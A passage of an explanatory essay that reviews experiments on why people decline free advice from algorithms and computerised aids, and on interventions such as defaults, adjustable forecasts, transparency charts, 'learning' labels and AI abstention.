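Participants could click a symbol on the screen to see, for free, which orders a computerised aid recommended and how many points they would bring. It recommended seven small orders worth 14 points, or €5.60, the highest possible payout. Participants didn't know that it was the highest, but they could compare the 14 points with the score of their own selection before committing themselves. Getting and checking the advice therefore took very little effort.

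In the first of two experiments, everyone made a decision and then had a chance to revise it. One group could open the aid from the start, while the other could open it only when revising. If people dislike finding out that they were wrong, the second group should have been more reluctant to look, because the aid could contradict an answer they had already given. But they were no more reluctant, as 185 of the 218 people in that group (85%) opened the aid, compared with about 83% at one decision and 73% at the other in the group that had it from the start.

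The 33 people who left the aid closed had not already solved the problem. They earned €2.07 on average, compared with €4.65 for those who opened it. Even the first attempts of those who opened it, made without the aid, had averaged €3.09. The people who left it closed may have been overconfident or hurrying through the study, and their earnings fit either explanation.

The second experiment added another participant, B, who started with 8 points and lost one for every unit by which the accepted orders' total differed from 100. There were now two aids. One recommended the same seven orders, which paid the decision-maker €5.60 and B €0.40. The other recommended five orders totaling exactly 100 units, which paid the decision-maker and B €3.20 each. Some decision-makers saw both aids, while others saw one and could click to reveal the other.

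| Version | What people did | Number of people | Own payout | B's payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aids visible | – | 152 | €3.25 | €1.04 |
| B's aid hidden | Opened it | 76 | €3.98 | €1.28 |
| B's aid hidden | Left it closed | 74 | €2.83 | €1.19 |
| Own aid hidden | Opened it | 75 | €4.19 | €0.99 |
| Own aid hidden | Left it closed | 44 | €2.31 | €1.94 |

About half of the people left B's aid closed when it was hidden, but this didn't lead to more selfish results. Decision-makers earned €3.41 on average in that version and €3.25 when both aids were visible, a gap small enough to be chance. When the decision-makers' own aid was hidden, 37% left it closed, and B earned about €1.34 on average instead of €1.04, a difference unlikely to be chance.

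Momsen and colleagues suggest that people avoided information that could tempt them to act selfishly, and so committed themselves to a more generous choice. This explanation drops the assumption that a person who learns something will then choose as she would have wanted beforehand. Someone who wants to be fair, but knows she would take the €5.60 if she saw how to get it, has a good reason not to look. The explanation also fits the finding that more people left their own aid closed here (37%) than in the group that first chose alone in the other experiment (15%), where nobody else's money was involved.

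But B's earnings would also rise if people left the aid closed out of laziness, because they would be less likely to find the selfish solution. The second experiment already showed one aid on the screen, which people might have thought was enough help. The payouts don't look like those of committed altruists either. Anyone who wanted to be fair could have copied the visible aid and earned €3.20 each for themselves and B, but the 44 people who didn't look averaged €2.31 for themselves and €1.94 for B. Some may have copied it, but others clearly did something worse for both. Momsen and colleagues discuss alternative explanations, and Exley and Kessler's control would help to choose between them. If both payouts went to other people, nobody would be tempted to be selfish, so any remaining refusals would have another cause.

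In *Giving as a self-control problem*, Figueroa, Mol and colleagues (2025) offer better support for the idea that people manage their own generosity. They found that an emotional video made people give more, and that people avoided it more often than an unemotional one. They conclude that some people foresee how they will react and use this to commit themselves to either selfishness or altruism. This motive requires a conflict between one's own interests and someone else's, so it can't explain why people skip advice on a film quiz or a share price forecast.

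## What raises the use of free advice?

Researchers have tried many ways of getting people to use free advice, and the results can help explain why people refuse it. If using the advice takes too much effort, making it take effect automatically should help. If people want to keep control of the decision, letting them overrule the algorithm should help. If they doubt its accuracy, they need a reason to trust it. Threatening people with a loss has had such mixed effects that it is not much use for increasing the use of advice or for explaining why people refuse it. People can also follow advice more often without making better decisions.

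### An adviser that acts unless stopped

For *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) recruited 1,000 people in Britain in May 2022 for a short online session, then invited them to manage £50 of experimental money for ten weeks. At the end, they paid 100 randomly chosen investors the value of their portfolios.

A third of the participants heard nothing about an adviser. Another third learned that an algorithm would recommend a portfolio every week, suited to the risk preference they had shown when choosing among five lotteries. For the remaining third, the algorithm would invest the money itself every week, but they could overrule it.

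It was hard to invest well in this market. Cash lost 10% of its value each week. Two risky assets each nearly tripled in one of three equally likely situations and lost 90% in the other two. They paid off in different situations, so a cautious investor would hold equal amounts of both. A mix of 40% cash and 30% in each of these assets did better in all three situations than the remaining risky asset, which looked attractive because it gained 20% in two of them.

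| | No adviser | Algorithm recommends | Algorithm acts by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up for the market | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Visited the platform in the last week | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| Held only cash in the last week | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Share of weeks in which the portfolio moved in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Share of money in the inferior asset | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Average loss from imperfect choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

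The offer of free help did not detectably change how many people took part, although the researchers could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. People who disliked algorithms had little reason to stay away, since they could ignore the recommendations or overrule the program. People who wanted help had little reason to join for it, because they didn't yet know how useful it would be. Only 100 of the 742 people who invested were paid for their portfolios, so even the £7.45 that the default adviser saved was worth about £1 per person on average.

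Lambrecht and colleagues measured the losses in certainty equivalents. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that a person would value as highly as the gamble. The £7.45 is therefore an estimate of how much better the portfolios suited their owners, not of extra earnings. The recommendations alone account for £4.63 of it, and implementing them by default adds another £2.82.

The researchers defined the algorithm's portfolio as the best one and calculated it from a single lottery choice with prizes of no more than about £2. Someone with a different taste for risk when £50 was at stake may have been right to ignore it. But hardly anybody had a good reason to hold the inferior asset, although one investor wrote to the researchers that it was "clearly the most attractive of the choices". People with either kind of adviser put much less money into that asset.

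The figures for cash overstate the default's effect. The first two groups started with all their money in cash, so anyone who never touched the portfolio still held only cash in the last week. In the default group, the algorithm always bought some risky assets, though only 7% of the portfolio for the most cautious people. A cautious person could therefore go from "in the market" to "only cash" by selling very little.

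Visits to the platform are better evidence of whether people consulted the advice. In the last week, 58% of the people with free recommendations did not visit despite weekly reminders, so they presumably did not see the recommendations. People with free recommendations were not significantly more likely to visit than people with no adviser. People whose algorithm acted by default visited most, although they had the least need to. In about two-thirds of their visits they only checked or confirmed the portfolio, and in the rest they overruled the algorithm.

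Effort explains much of this pattern. Changing a portfolio every week is a chore, and the gain in any one week is small. Dislike of algorithms explains less, since people who strongly disliked them would have overruled the program more often.

The success of the default also fits the loss explanation. Someone who accepts a recommendation has to give up her current portfolio, which may feel like a loss. With the default, she already holds the recommended portfolio, so the loss would come from leaving it. The researchers could have separated effort from attachment by having everyone confirm a portfolio each week, so that keeping the old one took as many clicks as accepting the new one.

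One result suggests that feelings played a part. After weeks in which every risky asset fell, people in the default group who visited the platform moved further away from the algorithm's portfolio, while the group with recommendations showed no clear change. Each week's outcome was independent of the last, so a bad week was no reason to think worse of the algorithm. People may have blamed it more for losses when it had made the investments than when they had entered the portfolio themselves. Lambrecht and colleagues don't call this regret, because they couldn't see what each person would have chosen without the algorithm.

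A default makes bad advice more effective too, as the film quiz showed when wrong answers appeared on the screen without a click.

### A small say in the forecast

Most people in the 2015 forecasting experiments could use the model only by giving up control over the forecasts. The same team later let people adjust the model's forecasts. In the first of four experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), 288 people predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked in a maths test. They knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

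Another experiment, with 816 people, varied how far they could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. The share was 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2.

Several explanations fit these results poorly. People who want to correct the model's mistakes should care a lot about the limit, because a change of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5. If people are attached to their own forecasts, they should resist a limit of 2, which makes them give up nearly all of each forecast, yet they accepted it almost as readily as a limit of 10. The results fit better with the explanation that people want some part in the decision, however small.

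But each person saw only one limit, and 2 percentiles is hard to judge without another figure to compare it with. If people had seen all three limits side by side, they might well have preferred the widest.

The choice in these experiments also mixes consulting the model with delegating to it. People who turned the model down never saw its forecasts, so someone who wanted to see them and then decide for herself could not. The last experiment comes closer to an offer of free advice. After a first round of forecasts, 818 people chose how to make ten more. They could use the model's forecasts unchanged, use their own without seeing the model's, or see the model's and adjust them. Half could adjust them freely, and the other half by at most 10 percentiles.

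The published test statistics imply the following split, with the average error of each group in percentiles:

| Choice for the second round | Share of people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts, adjusted by up to 10 | 31% | 17.9 |
| Model's forecasts, adjusted freely | 32% | 20.3 |
| Model's forecasts unchanged | 21% | 18.2 |
| Own forecasts, without seeing the model's | 16% | 24.5 |

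About one person in six preferred not to see the forecasts. Some of them could have adjusted the forecasts only within a limit, and may have disliked that. The others could have looked at the forecasts and still entered whatever they wanted. By the theorem on free information, a careful person has no reason to refuse that offer. The people who declined to see the forecasts were also the least accurate forecasters, but they may have been less careful to begin with.

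Letting people adjust the model's forecasts in the first round made them more willing to use it unchanged afterwards. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% then chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. People who had not been able to adjust the forecasts also became less satisfied and less confident when they learned how large the errors were, while the others did not. People may therefore lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err partly because they had no say in its forecasts.

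### When people edit good advice

Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts improves accuracy when it leads them to use those forecasts instead of their own worse ones, but reduces accuracy when they spoil forecasts they would otherwise have accepted.

In the table, people who switch from their own forecasts to freely adjusted ones cut their error by about 4 percentiles, while people who would otherwise have used the model unchanged add about 2. Free adjustment therefore improves accuracy overall if it attracts more than roughly one person of the first kind for every two of the second. When adjustments are limited to 10 percentiles, the second group loses almost no accuracy. These estimates assume that the groups differ only in what they chose, which is probably not quite true.

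More use didn't always bring better forecasts. In the team's second experiment, 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Letting people change ten of the model's forecasts raised the share who chose it from 47% to 77%, but people given this option forecast no better on average than those who couldn't change any. Many who chose the model made large changes to those ten forecasts.

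A newer experiment separates the two effects. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, choose between forecasts from an algorithm and forecasts from another person. Both sources were equally accurate, and participants knew it. When they couldn't adjust the forecasts, people chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option to adjust them raised this by 7 percentage points. Because the sources were equally accurate, choosing the algorithm more often couldn't improve accuracy, so the remaining effect came from the editing, which made the forecasts less accurate. People were also less likely to change the forecasts with the largest errors than those with small ones.

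Participants in Sele and Chugunova's Zurich experiment had to take advice from either a person or an algorithm, so the experiment measured which adviser they preferred, not whether they wanted advice. The effects were much larger in the American experiments, where people chose between the model and their own judgment. This suggests that letting people adjust a forecast mostly makes it easier for them to set aside their own judgment, and makes algorithms only slightly more attractive relative to human advisers.

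### Showing how the algorithm works

People often say they distrust algorithms because they can't see how the algorithms work. If that is why they refuse advice, an explanation should help, and it might even replace the option of adjusting the forecasts.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from facts such as the temperature and the time of day. The participants knew that demand averaged 190 bikes and that the algorithm's predictions were off by about 80. Half saw charts showing how each fact raised or lowered the prediction. Some participants had to accept the predictions unchanged or do without them, some could adjust them by up to 50 bikes, and some saw every prediction and could use it however they liked.

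Among people who had to choose whether to use the algorithm, 74% chose it when they could adjust its predictions and 51% when they couldn't, which repeats the earlier result with a new task. The charts made little difference, as 64% chose the algorithm with them and 60% without. Because only 180 people faced the choice, the true effect of the charts could be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one.

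The charts may also have been the wrong kind of explanation. People saw them before they knew they would have to choose, and the charts described the algorithm in general, but people may want to know why it predicts 300 bikes this Tuesday morning. An explanation didn't detectably help in the Korean pension experiment either. A better explanation won't help people who skip it to save effort.

People who couldn't adjust the algorithm's predictions were off by 128 bikes on average, those who could move them by 50 were off by 110, and those who saw every prediction and could use it freely were off by 100. Giving people the predictions without asking them to commit to anything therefore worked at least as well as asking them to choose. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the algorithm, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions, so some people improved on the advice. But on average, people's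 changes made the predictions less accurate, and they would have done better by copying the algorithm.

### Reasons to trust the algorithm

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. Someone who believes this has a reason to reject an algorithm after a few errors, since she expects it to keep making them, while a person who made the same errors might improve. When the researchers pointed out that the algorithm could learn, people avoided it less.

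*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) tests a simple "learning" label, which means that an algorithm's predictions will become more precise over time. In five studies with money at stake, 1,167 people did financial or health tasks and could use an algorithm. They used it more when it carried the label. Once the algorithm's accuracy passed a certain threshold, use also rose faster with the label than without it.

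This result fits an explanation based on beliefs about accuracy. A pure distaste for machines would not predict it, because people with that distaste would also dislike machines that learn. Suppose the person who is 60% sure of A has seen an algorithm get 6 answers right out of 10. If she thinks its accuracy is fixed, she might estimate it at 60%, and its advice is worth nothing to her. If she thinks it has been learning and is now right 70% of the time, the advice is worth £1 on a £10 question.

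Whether the label improves decisions depends on whether it is true. If the algorithm does improve, the label corrects a mistake. If the formula is fixed, the label would encourage people to rely on improvement that won't happen. It is reassuring that use rose faster with the label as accuracy improved, since this suggests that people who saw the label were still paying attention to how well the algorithm did.

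People can also misjudge their own ability, and practice seems to correct this. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), people predicted in each of 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall. They could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, usually much better than their own guesses. They earned money for accuracy and saw the result after every round. Over time they judged their own ability better and used the algorithm more.

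The overconfidence explanation predicted this result, but it looks like the opposite of the 2015 finding that people abandon a model after watching it make mistakes. One difference is that people had 40 rounds rather than 15, which gave them far more evidence about their own accuracy. The tasks also differed. A prediction that a share will rise is either right or wrong, so people can easily count how many more the algorithm got right. In the 2015 experiments, even the better forecaster was wrong most of the time, so people had to compare the sizes of the errors.

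### Advising less often

If each recommendation takes effort to weigh, people might follow more of them if they received fewer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each question had two good options and two or three bad ones. People answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer.

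The AI gave one group advice on every question. The other group had learned beforehand that the AI would advise only when its advice was highly valuable, and on two questions picked at random by the researchers, they saw only "No advice available." On the last two questions the AI advised everyone, and it always recommended a good option that the person had not already picked.

| Last two questions | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes stayed silent |
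|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice: 115 self-rated experts | 38% | 53% |
| Followed the advice: 340 others | 73% | 68% |
| Final answer good: self-rated experts | 78% | 87% |
| Final answer good: others | 90% | 85% |

The experts here are people who rated their own financial skill highest, not professionals. Their actual accuracy didn't predict how they reacted to the silences. The drop among the others was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was too large for that.

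Withholding the advice some of the time seems to have kept the experts from tiring of it. Among experts whose first answer was bad, those who always got advice followed it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those who sometimes got none followed the advice they did get 61% of the time early on and 67% later. The AI never recommended a bad option and people never learned whether they had been right, so they weren't reacting to mistakes.

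Wolczynski and colleagues explain this by the mental effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's opinion with one's own. Experts who had experienced the silences did report less effort, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. But in the main analysis, this reduction accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which the experts' use of the advice rose, and the rest is still unexplained. The experts also rated their effort after the last question, so some of them may have found the AI less tiring because they had agreed with it more.

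The advice appeared without a click, so the experiment tests whether people follow advice, not whether they consult it. Following advice more often does not always improve decisions, because when someone's first answer was already good, the AI recommended the other good option and switching gained her nothing. The experts' final answers did improve, but part of their 9-point lead was there before they saw any advice, since 71% of their first answers were good, compared with 65% among the experts who had always received advice.

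In the four questions where the silences occurred, 83% of all participants' final answers were good in the group that experienced the silences, against 91% in the other group. On the last two questions, the figures were 86% and 87%. The silences therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points over the six questions. An AI that stayed silent only when it was likely to be wrong would reduce accuracy less, but the researchers deliberately withheld only good advice.
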